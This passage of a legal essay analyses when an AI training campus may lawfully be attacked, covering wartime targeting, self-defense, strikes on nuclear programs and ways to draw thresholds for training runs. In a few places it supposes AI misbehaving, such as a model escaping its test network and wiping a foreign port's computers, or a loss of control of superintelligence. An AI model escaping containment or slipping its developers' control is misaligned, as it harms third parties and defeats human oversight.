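The treatment of weapons research is the best legal precedent for attacking a place because of what it may produce. In 1956 the ICRC proposed a list of military objectives. Its ninth entry, which the ICTY committee reproduces, covers "research centres for experiments on and the development of weapons and war material".

The list never became binding. It belonged to the ICRC's *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1956), to which governments hardly reacted. According to a note in one published version, *Draft Rules for the Limitation of the Dangers* (1957), the annex meant to contain the list had not been drafted. The rules would have protected even a listed site if destroying it offered no military advantage.

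Later sources support the entry. Dinstein includes laboratories for developing new weapons among objects that are military by nature. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition treated Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical research and production as one of its target categories.

The most famous attack of this kind took place on the night of August 17–18, 1943, when nearly 600 British bombers struck Peenemünde on Germany's Baltic coast. Engineers there were developing the V-2, a rocket that had flown in tests but would not hit a city for more than a year. The bombers aimed at the scientists' housing as well as the workshops, and killed several hundred foreign laborers in a nearby camp. Most estimates put the delay to the rocket at between a few weeks and two months.

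The British raid on Peenemünde is a good example of a state attacking a weapon before anyone could use it. But the German armed forces ran the site, the rocket being developed there was for bombardment, and the British had aerial photographs of it. So the British did not have to guess what the engineers were working on or who wanted it.

The raid is a poor guide to how much civilian harm the law now permits. The modern definition did not exist in 1943, and the ICTY committee notes that, at best, bombers in that war could be relied on to hit within one to five miles of a target, depending on the period. A modern commander with precision weapons would be accountable for hitting the laborers' camp.

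If Campus South has no defense customer, it resembles a commercial rocket company whose engines might one day carry warheads. The ICRC entry covers centers for developing weapons, which describes the work the staff are doing and not everything they might discover by accident. General training sometimes produces military abilities that nobody ordered, as it did with the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. An attacker could argue that every frontier developer is therefore running a weapons laboratory, but this stretches the category too far. If a government saw those hacking skills and ordered the company to improve them for its cyber forces, the next run would fit the category much better.

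### Three versions of Campus South

Suppose the war began in May and the training run at Campus South is expected to finish in August. The table gives the probable status of the campus in three versions of the case.

| What South is doing | Narrow reading (Just Security) | Broad reading (Alcala and Nasu) |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial run with no defense link | Civilian | Civilian, unless the army is likely to need its chips |
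| Commercial run, with an army contract for the finished model | Military only if the army is almost certain to use the model | Probably military if the contract is firm and the army has no good alternative |
| Run devoted to a weapons task | Military | Military |

**No defense link.** The attacker knows that South is the largest cluster in the country and that governments commandeer private property in wartime. These facts are not enough to allow an attack. The company has not decided whether to offer the model to the army, so there is not yet any intended military use for the attacker to know about.

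The result could change if the attacker destroyed North and then intercepted an order to move the army's work to South. South would then resemble the luxury liner, and an attack might be lawful before the first military request arrived. But the reason would be that South's chips could run the army's existing model, not that a frontier model was being trained there. An attacker who can't show a defense link therefore has a better argument for attacking South as spare capacity than as the place where a new model is being trained.

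The purpose test applies to the object under attack, which here is the South cluster. An army with a contract for the finished model may plan to run it at North and never send a request to South. South can still have a military purpose because of what it produces, just as a tank factory is a target because of the tanks it makes, even though the factory itself is not used in combat.

It is harder to say how military the product has to be. South is much like an arms factory if the army pays for the run and sets its requirements. If the army buys the same model as every bank and retailer, South is more like a textile mill that sells some of its cloth to a maker of uniforms. Dinstein uses textiles to illustrate how difficult it is to separate civilian from military industry, and there is no settled answer for such a mill.

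The contract also has to make a difference to the fighting. The army already has a model, so the difference depends on how much better the new one would be. If the army needs four months to connect the new model to its other systems, a strike in July would delay an improvement due in December. If the company can resume training from its last saved copy at another site and finish six weeks late, the army loses six weeks' use of a somewhat better model.

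An attack would probably be lawful if the contract committed this run to the army, the fighting was likely to continue after the model was delivered, and the company could not soon finish the run elsewhere. It would probably be unlawful if the army was one customer among many for a slightly improved product. Official statements could help the attacker's case. After a sworn declaration like Stanley's about Grok, for example, a government would find it hard to argue that its contract was a formality.

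Destroying South before delivery may deprive the army of the model. Once the army has the weights, under Just Security's reading, past training alone does not make the campus a target unless South keeps updating the army's copy. An attacker that relies on the contract therefore has a reason to strike early, when it knows least about how good the model will be.

**A weapons task.** Now the government asks the company to use all of South to train a model that finds flaws in the enemy's air-defense software. Under both readings, the campus is a military objective even though it is privately owned. This is true even before the model is finished, just as it was for the V-2.

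Satellite images would not show an attacker what task the cluster is running, and Buzatu notes that companies deliberately keep outsiders from seeing what their cloud systems process. To find out, a commander would need something like an intercepted order or an informant inside the company. A commander who bombed South only because of its size would have failed to verify the target, even if investigators later found the cyberweapon in the ruins.

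### Weighing the harm to civilians

An attack on a military objective can still be unlawful. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In the ICTY committee's examples, an army may not bomb a refugee camp only because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even though a farmer is plowing nearby. The law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage in cases between these extremes, and the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would give them the same relative weight.

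The rule gives little protection to a pure training campus that is a military objective. South employs relatively few people for its size and has no customers who depend on it daily. If it stands far from any town, a strike at night might kill almost nobody. Campus North supports banks, retailers and hospitals, so an attacker has much more civilian harm to weigh there, even though North is the campus the army is using.

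Some of that harm may not count. According to Just Security, an attacker must consider foreseeable indirect effects, such as patients dying because a hospital has lost its computer systems. Mere inconvenience does not count, and trouble with online banking counts only if it causes physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of service counts when it has no physical consequences, or whether data is an object that an attack can damage. The loss of a future model that might have helped cure a disease would presumably be too uncertain to weigh, much as a possible future weapon is too uncertain to attack.

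Lawyers also disagree about how to treat the civilian parts of a shared facility. In the American and Israeli view, a building that qualifies as a military objective does so as a whole, so the attacker need not weigh damage to its civilian parts. Israel took this position after it destroyed the Jalaa media building in Gaza in 2021, saying that Hamas had used part of it. The ICRC holds that the attacker must weigh such damage and try to limit it.

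For a training cluster, the difference could be tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a site like the $35.8 billion Colossus 2 used a tenth of its equipment for a weapons task and the rest for civilian work. If a strike destroyed everything, the ICRC's approach would require the attacker to weigh roughly $32 billion of damage to civilian property. The American and Israeli approach would count none of that damage if the site is a single object. Both approaches would count deaths and injuries among civilian staff.

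It is unclear when a campus counts as a single object. Just Security limits the American and Israeli view to things that an attacker cannot hit in part, and notes that opinions differ about larger areas, such as a base with civilian buildings on it. Alcala and Nasu want to examine a data center's buildings, servers and data separately. A training run makes separation harder, because the chips in several halls may be working on one computation. An attacker could reasonably call those halls one machine, but could not reasonably include a neighboring hall that only runs a shopping service.

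Moffet and Travers take a stricter position than either camp. They argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful without any need to weigh the harm, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of the law of cyber operations, which concerns cases where an attacker could have used a more precise cyberweapon. Their argument is strong when such a weapon is available, but when none is, treating every strike on a shared site as indiscriminate would let an army protect its servers by renting space among hospitals' servers. Most other accounts deal with that problem through the proportionality rule.

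An attacker must also take feasible precautions, which may include choosing a less destructive method. There are more such methods for stopping a training run than for stopping many military activities. A long power interruption or damage to the links between chips can stop a run without destroying the campus, and a cyber operation might stop it without hurting anyone. If one of these methods would work about as well as a missile, the attacker would have to choose it instead. If cutting the power also left a nearby town without electricity, the attacker would have to weigh the harm to civilians.

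Finally, an attacker's own explanation can become evidence against it. Lattimer points out that international judges have convicted commanders of attacking civilians even when the operation also served a military aim. A government that bombed the purely commercial version of South and announced that it had prevented a future superintelligence would be admitting to an attack on a civilian object. If South had been training a weapon, the same announcement would not by itself make the strike unlawful, but a tribunal might wonder whether the government knew about the weapon when it attacked or discovered it afterward.

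## May a state strike a training run before any war has begun?

If a rival state bombed Campus South in peacetime, it would first have to show that it had a legal right to use force at all, and then that the campus was a proper target. A body of rules separate from the law of armed conflict governs the first question.

A peacetime strike would have to satisfy both the rules on when a state may use force and the rules on what it may attack in war, because the first bomb would begin an armed conflict. Proof that South was training a cyberweapon would make the campus a military objective during a war, but it would not entitle a rival to start one.

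### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American legal scholars, list three exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024): the other state's consent, authorization by the UN Security Council, and self-defense. Neither the United States nor China is likely to consent to the bombing of its own clusters, and each can veto a Security Council resolution. A state that wanted to attack either country's clusters would therefore have to rely on self-defense.

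Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that an armed attack is a use of force with serious scale and effects. A minor use of force therefore does not give the victim state the right to respond with force, although the United States rejects this distinction between a use of force and an armed attack.

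Read literally, Article 51 requires that the attack has already begun. Many lawyers accept a somewhat wider right, which also lets a state strike to stop an attack that is about to happen. They trace this right to an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into New York State and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

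A preventive strike, by contrast, is meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, writes that lawyers still debate whether pre-emptive force is lawful, but finds no basis for preventive force in Article 51 or in what states do and accept as law. If pre-emptive force is lawful, Roscini would limit it to stopping an attack that is unavoidable and so close that the victim has no time to try anything else.

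The response must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is unnecessary if negotiation or sanctions would work, though a state need not try measures that it can reasonably expect to fail. Most scholars judge proportionality by what it takes to stop the attack, not by how much damage the victim has suffered. A single strike on a cluster might pass that test fairly easily. The striking state would have more difficulty with the prior requirement, which is to identify an armed attack that it is defending itself against.

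### Is training a model a use of force?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) defines force as requiring a weapon and harmful effects. Those effects include deaths and physical damage, and Buchan would add serious damage to computer systems or data. A training run adjusts numbers inside a company's own machines and harms nobody abroad. Corn and Jensen concluded that China's AI development was extremely unlikely to be a use of force against the United States or an imminent armed attack.

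This could change if the model did damage during training. Suppose South's model got out of its test network and wiped the computers of a foreign port. Most writers think a state breaks the ban only if it intends to use force, but Buchan argues that intention is unnecessary. The foreign government would still have to attribute a private company's accident to the state and show that the damage was serious enough to be an armed attack. It would then have a right to use force to stop the damage, which is much narrower than a right to stop a run because of what it may produce.

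Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, and a threat requires intention. A government might be making one if it announced that it would use the finished model to disarm its neighbor, but it would not be if it said nothing, however worried the neighbor was. Even an unlawful threat would not be enough to justify bombing, because Article 51 refers to an armed attack.

The ban on threats is more awkward for supporters of MAIM, who want states to signal in advance what they would sabotage. A threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb a rival's data center in peacetime would probably violate Article 2(4) even if it never attacked.

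The milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are easier to defend. Corn and Jensen think most cyber sabotage falls below the threshold of force, though it can still be unlawful if it coerces another state on matters that state has the right to decide for itself. But more and more states hold that a cyber operation can be a use of force without physical damage if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Erasing the weights of a frontier run might come close to a use of force, especially if the developer had no saved copy.

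### What could be imminent about a training run?

To call a strike on South pre-emptive, a lawyer would have to show that an attack was imminent, because the *Caroline* test concerns only the attack. The end of the training run is the easiest event to predict, but a finished model is not an attack. The model's abilities are harder to predict, since the developer may learn what they are only during evaluation. An attack would also require South's government to decide to use the model against someone, and it could hardly have planned that in any detail without knowing what the model could do.

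Some lawyers prefer a looser test that does not depend on how soon the attack will come. More than twenty years ago Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed that a state may act in its last window of opportunity to stop an almost certain attack. In 2022, when explaining why Russia's invasion of Ukraine failed this test, Schmitt listed three requirements: the enemy must be able to attack, it must have decided to attack, and the defender must need to act now.

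Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, points out in *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025) that Schmitt relaxed the first requirement three years later. Writing about Israel's attack on Iran, Schmitt argued that it could be enough that the enemy was likely to acquire the capability soon. His reasons were that Iran was working in secret, could put a weapon together quickly and could then store it underground. These reasons apply quite well to AI, because outsiders cannot see what a run is producing and a developer could quickly copy the finished weights to many sites.

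Heller denies that either version of the test is law. By his count, only the United States, Britain, Australia and Israel have supported it, while the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have rejected any widening of Article 51. He also asks how near "near-term" has to be and how likely the enemy must be to succeed. These questions would be even harder to answer about a training run. An intelligence agency can estimate how many months a country needs to build a nuclear bomb because other countries have built them, but nobody has yet built a model that lets its owner ignore nuclear deterrence.

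The last window for a strike may also not close when a training run ends. A finished model still needs chips to run, so a state that later saw its enemy using the model to prepare an attack could strike the data centers then. Waiting would lose the last chance only if the model quickly made its owner invulnerable, as some people fear an intelligence recursion would.

The requirement of a decision to attack is the hardest for the potential claim to meet. In the earlier model of preventive war, the declining state could do better by fighting when the run had roughly a one in four chance of success. Schmitt's original test requires near certainty of an attack, not of a successful run. A government could therefore have a rational reason to strike South and still be far from having a legal one.

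### The "act of war" argument

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. They are replying to Rehman and colleagues, who objected that threatening to sabotage a rival's project was "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this objection confuses self-defense with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while its rivals are trying to preserve some balance of power.

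Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, because it might allow the rival to overcome nuclear deterrence. If waiting until the system exists would be too late, they would have to act while the rival is still trying to build it. Even if this argument is right, it covers only a bid for dominance and would not justify attacking a company that is training a slightly better chatbot.

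A lawyer could find some support for a strike before any war has begun in the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, because the judges would not rule out even the use of nuclear weapons by a state whose survival was at stake. But that passage is about how much force a state may use in self-defense, and it does not remove the need for an armed attack.

The UN Charter does not use the term "act of war", and Article 51 does not permit force to preserve the balance of power. Amassing superior weapons can be reckless or threatening without being an attack. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which gave the Soviet Union good reason to be afraid, but few lawyers would say that this entitled it to bomb Los Alamos.

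The claim is more convincing as part of Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that norms will change. Customary law can change too, but only if states generally act on the new rule and accept it as law. Their comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear program is weak evidence that this has happened. A powerful state was willing to act preventively, but most other states did not agree that it had the right to do so.

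### A treaty that would permit strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The draft treaty published with the book would prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Article XII would allow any party to use force against a violation.

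*Article XII* cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI", or artificial superintelligence. Its justification is the danger of losing control of the system, while Hendrycks and Khoja's rests on someone wanting to dominate.

The draft sets out conditions for what it calls Protective Actions. A party needs credible evidence that someone is doing, or imminently intends to do, prohibited work toward superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with a cyber operation, seize chips or destroy hardware by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party may not use it to take territory or change a government. The party must publicly explain what it is attacking and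 what would make it stop, and a council of the treaty's members reviews the action afterward.

These are sensible limits, but they do not solve the problem with Article 51. *Article XII* requires the research to be imminent, whereas the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack. A loss of control is also not obviously an armed attack by anyone. The developing state would be more like a country building a dangerous dam above its neighbor's cities, which gives the neighbor a very serious complaint but is not an attack.

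A state might instead draw on the dam case to plead necessity, which sometimes excuses breaking an obligation to avoid a grave and imminent danger. Necessity does not excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule that states cannot set aside by agreement. Lawyers usually count the ban on aggression among these rules. In a petition published by Völkerrechtsblog, scholars accused Israel and the United States of illegally attacking Iran in June 2025 and called for the defense of these basic norms.

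The treaty could do more between members. A state that joined would consent to some Protective Actions against itself and promise not to retaliate against measured ones. Consent given years earlier may still be a weak basis for bombing a country whose current government objects, but the members would at least have agreed on what they were prohibiting and what a violator could do to end an attack.

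*Article XII* also applies to states that have not joined the treaty. A treaty cannot bind a non-member without its agreement, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The members could declare among themselves that a strike was not aggression, but a non-member they bombed would not have to accept this. To strike it lawfully, the members would still need a Security Council resolution or a valid claim of self-defense.

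If all five permanent members of the Security Council joined the treaty, they might persuade the Council to authorize force against an outsider. The legal authority would come from the Council, and the treaty would supply the political agreement. If the United States or China stayed out, it could veto the resolution, so the treaty would give the weakest legal basis for acting against the countries best able to build superintelligence.

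Very wide membership could also help show that customary law has changed. If 180 states declared that stopping superintelligence was self-defense and acted accordingly, they would have a much better case than the four states on Heller's list have now. A critic could still reply that only a rule of equal rank can modify a peremptory norm, but that reply would have far less practical force.

### Regulating the preparation instead

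The law could also impose duties on a state while it prepares for war, without giving anyone the right to bomb it. Lubin's *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025) takes this approach. *Jus ante bellum* means just preparation for war. Lubin divides preparation into developing and stockpiling arms, placing forces and equipment in advance, gathering intelligence, and training soldiers.

Existing law only partly covers military preparations made before a war. A state that holds maneuvers or moves ammunition along a border may be threatening force, but the law on threats is poorly developed. Additional Protocol I requires the 174 states that have joined it to check that new weapons and methods of warfare comply with the law of armed conflict, but only a handful publicly acknowledge doing so.

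Lubin mainly worries that engineers will build future war crimes into military software in peacetime. In one invented example, developers train a fleet of drones on data from rural battles. An army sends the drones into a city, where they mistake people repairing rooftop antennas for fighters. A review during development could catch this error before anyone died.

This would be useful if South took on a weapons task or an army ordered its model. It would be less useful for the purely commercial run, which does not fit easily into any of Lubin's four categories, and it would not address the danger that a model could pass every legal review and still give its owner overwhelming power. Lubin does not propose a single set of rules, but the approach has an advantage over the "act of war" argument, because a government that thought a rival was preparing irresponsibly could demand a review or an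 explanation without claiming to be under attack.

### Osirak, Syria and Iran

States have used force against technology that had not yet become a weapon. The three best-known cases concern nuclear programs, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects.

| Attack | What was operating | Under inspection? | Reaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Nothing, since the reactor had no fuel loaded | Yes | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council | Disputed |
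| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Nothing, though the reactor was reportedly almost complete | No, Syria had not declared it | Very little protest | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, from June 2025 | Three known enrichment plants | Yes, but with serious gaps | Wide criticism, but no condemnation by the Council | Disputed |

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel claimed self-defense, saying that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also made an early form of the last-window argument, that it had to act before Iraq loaded the fuel because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over the city.

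The UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned Israel's attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter. It noted that Iraq had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities and that the IAEA considered the inspections satisfactory. It recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program and to redress for the damage, and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. All 15 Council members, including the United States, voted for the resolution, but it imposed no sanctions.

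The attack delayed the reactor, which Iraq never completed, but Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors discovered a large weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether Israel delayed an Iraqi bomb or gave Saddam Hussein a reason to pursue one with more determination.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. American officials later said it was a nearly complete nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this and cleared the site, but in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared.

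Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, which makes this attack the most successful of the three at stopping a program. But it is a poor legal precedent. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, so at the time it offered no legal justification for other states to accept or reject. Those states may have kept quiet because they were unsure what had happened or had little sympathy for Syria, not because they thought Israel had acted lawfully.

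Israel began bombing Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Inspectors had been visiting Iran's declared sites, but on June 12 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations. That day Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency had planned to inspect it on June 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the bombing prevented the inspection.

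Israel told the Security Council that this was "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". American intelligence had concluded earlier in the year that Iran could make weapons-grade uranium within days, but that it was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build a weapon. Iran therefore lacked both the capability and the decision required by Schmitt's 2022 version of the test.

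The United States said that it was defending Israel. This justification depends on Israel's own right to use force. Some supporters based that right on an existing war between Israel and Iran. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law published a reply arguing that the two countries were not engaged in intense fighting on June 13 and that the law presumes peace in doubtful cases.

The question came up again on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel launched another attack on Iran. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the threat imminent. According to Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, he reasoned that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would probably respond by attacking American bases. By that reasoning, an ally's plan to attack can create the imminent threat that justifies joining the attack.

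The government later defended the war on different grounds. On April 21, Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's chief lawyer, issued an opinion that Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum* describes as the administration's longest explanation of its legal case. In that opinion, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026, reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library), Rubinstein argues, without relying on imminence, that Iran, Israel and the United States had been at war since at least June 2025, that the ceasefire did not end the war, and that a state need not justify each round of fighting anew. Roscini, by contrast, holds that necessity and proportionality apply for as long as a state is defending itself.

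An attacker that could show it was already at war with its target would not have to show that a training run was an imminent threat. The United States and China are not fighting each other, so neither could easily justify a first strike this way. Governments that fight each other on and off for years could do so much more easily, and a data center built during a ceasefire might have less legal protection than its owner expects.

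Rubinstein comes closer to the reasoning behind the potential claim in a footnote, which places the last effective chance to defend people from a hostile regime's nuclear attack before the regime has the weapon. A government that feared superintelligence could make nearly the same argument. But Rubinstein ties the argument to the unique destructive power of nuclear missiles and to a state that has openly called for another's destruction, which a company training a commercial model has not done.

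Most legal opinion was against the attacks on Iran. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), which defends the 2026 war, acknowledges that a large part of the profession disagrees. In the Security Council in June 2025, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, although several governments opposed Iran's pursuit of a bomb.

Nobody can say with confidence how long the attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. President Trump said the United States had "obliterated" the main facilities, while other assessments suggested Iran could recover within months. Eight months later the United States was at war with Iran again, partly to ensure that Iran never had nuclear weapons.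 Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that attacks in the new war also hit nuclear facilities.

### What inspection was worth

Osirak is the clearest evidence that civilian status and inspections do not always prevent an attack. Israel bombed the reactor even though inspectors had reported no violation. Iran's plants are a weaker example because the IAEA had found serious violations and many governments doubted that the program was civilian. Israel also bombed a reactor that Syria had hidden.

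Inspection did affect how other governments reacted. The Security Council condemned Israel most firmly for attacking Osirak, which inspectors had vouched for, and said almost nothing about its attack on the site that Syria had concealed. If the company at Campus South let foreign inspectors in, it could show that it was not training a cyberweapon. This would help it win sympathy after an attack and might prevent one based on a mistake. It would not reassure a rival worried about what the company or its government might do with a genuinely commercial model. Israel had a similar worry about Osirak, since inspectors could verify what Iraq was doing but not what it would do later.

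Attacks also make inspection harder. In 1981 the Security Council warned that Israel's attack seriously threatened the whole inspection system. By November 2026, according to Murphy, Iran had kept the IAEA out of the bombed sites for almost a year and a half, and the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The agency does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. A state that bombed a training cluster would probably also lose whatever access it had to the developer's other sites, just when it most needed to know whether the run had resumed.

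### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Inspectors can measure nuclear material. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) puts Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at about 440.9 kilograms, which the IAEA can no longer verify. By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. There is no comparable way to measure the military potential of a training run. An inspector could perhaps count its operations, but the count would not show whether the resulting model could defeat an army, because two runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can produce models with very different abilities.

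Highly enriched uranium also has few uses. Most nuclear power plants run on fuel enriched to about 5% or less, so a large stockpile at 60% is some evidence of a government's intentions. A frontier model is useful to banks, hospitals, schools and armies, so owning one is much weaker evidence. The difference matters legally because both the *Caroline* test and Schmitt's original test depend on evidence that an attack is coming.

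Unlike a kilogram of uranium, a model's weights can be copied and kept in several countries at once. This makes the last-window argument more tempting, since a rival may want to strike before the copies spread, but it also makes a strike less effective. It is hard to argue that an attack was necessary for self-defense if it would delay a project by only a few weeks.

The chips are more like the uranium than the weights are, since their owner cannot copy them. A cluster also resembles an enrichment plant in some ways, because it is expensive, hard to hide and slow to replace. A state that destroyed enough clusters could limit how many copies of a model its rival could run, even if the rival kept the weights. But unlike an enrichment plant, which produces only enriched uranium, a cluster used for a training run might be serving hospitals by the time of the strike.

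Iraq, Syria and Iran had also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which they promised to accept inspections and not to build nuclear weapons. Other states could judge them against those promises and demand compliance before anyone used force. No comparable treaty prohibits a state from training a frontier model, so a government that bombed Campus South could not accuse its owner of breaking a promise.

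## If future potential is enough, what else becomes a military activity?

To train a model, Campus South needs chips from a factory that may be in another country, electricity from a power station, and engineers who studied at a university. The over-inclusiveness objection to the potential claim is that if South is military because its next model may shift the balance of power, the same reasoning seems to cover everything South depends on.

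The chip factory is the most awkward case because, judged by potential alone, it is more military than the training cluster. A rival that destroyed the factory would slow down every developer that bought from it, whereas destroying South would interrupt one company's run, which could continue from a saved copy elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

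If future potential is enough, some university research would also count as military activity. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, a day after Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Few ideas have mattered more to military power, but it would be strange to call Szilard's sketch a military activity.

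Ordinary cloud services also have a lot of potential. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of them. Google and Meta, which also train frontier models, had many of the others. Owners could switch many of these chips from other work to training where the links between the chips are fast enough.

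In their essay for the Lieber Institute, Alcala and Nasu extend their reasoning about potential military use to 3D printers, because a garage workshop can switch from making phone cases to making drone parts by loading a different file. They treat a printer as a target only if destroying it would also offer a definite military advantage. The claim that future potential is enough to make something a military activity has no such second requirement.

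### Is there a principle behind the claim?

Model weights are often only an input to a military capability, like the output of a factory or power station. Grok, for example, was only an input until engineers connected it to Maven. This weakens the possible argument that a training run is different because it produces the capability itself.

A better principle is that an activity is military by potential if it could give its owner a decisive advantage before rivals had time to respond. This excludes the power station, because electricity from elsewhere would do just as well, and the university, because its ideas usually spread for years before anyone can use them in war. It probably also excludes the chip factory, since chips give nobody an advantage until someone trains or runs a model on them.

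But this principle also excludes most frontier runs, which produce a somewhat better model that a competitor can match within months. It therefore supports the potential claim only for a rare kind of run, which a rival would need some way to recognize.

### Amount of compute

The simplest threshold is a number of operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That threshold would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, according to the figures in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says those figures include reinforcement learning and calls them "really bad news" for agreements based on monitoring compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's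 largest models may still have used more.

Lowering the threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cover more of the important runs, but also many others. At 40% of peak speed, about 3,200 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. The world's chips at the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 5,000 clusters of that size. A compute threshold also counts wasteful runs as dangerous, since a company can use an enormous number of operations to train a bad model.

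### Measured capability

A line could instead depend on what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. This is closer to what a rival fears, but no one can apply it until the model has been tested. Claude Mythos Preview would have counted as civilian until someone measured its hacking skills. By then Anthropic had the weights and could have copied them, so a rival that waited for the test results would have been too late to stop the run.

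Test thresholds also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models complete successfully 50% of the time. This length, counted in hours of skilled human work, doubles about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If governments had set a limit of 40 hours at that point, public models would have been on course to pass it about two months later.

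A measure that works during the run would help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code, so it could miss a hacking ability that developed at that stage. Outsiders also cannot see the loss unless the company shares it.

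### State direction or funding

Some projects would be military under almost any definition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. As Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, the government would use emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound, with the stated goal of a strategic monopoly. They oppose the idea partly because China could easily see the compound by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed.

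Campus South has no government money and takes no government orders, so this line would make it civilian. Anyone who adopts the line has therefore given up the claim that future potential is enough, because that claim applies regardless of intent. The line would also exclude a private company that sets out to build superintelligence for its own reasons, while counting harmless work as military, such as a medical model that a university trains with a public grant.

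### Size of the lead

Delaney argues that a state's supremacy depends on the gap between its AI capabilities and its rival's, not on reaching any particular level. That suggests counting a training run as military only if it would put its owner far ahead of its rivals.

This line matches a rival's fear better than the earlier ones, but it would be a very odd rule. South could become military because a Chinese laboratory fell behind, and civilian again when the laboratory caught up, even if nothing at South had changed. A country with no serious AI program would have to count every leading campus as military. Yet the rule would miss a careless company that lost control of its system without ever having a lead.

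The United States once put a relative threshold in its export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the export of weights from models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted models with openly published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A company's obligations could disappear because a competitor had released a better open model. At least anyone could test the best open model, unlike the best secret one. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

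### Intelligence recursion

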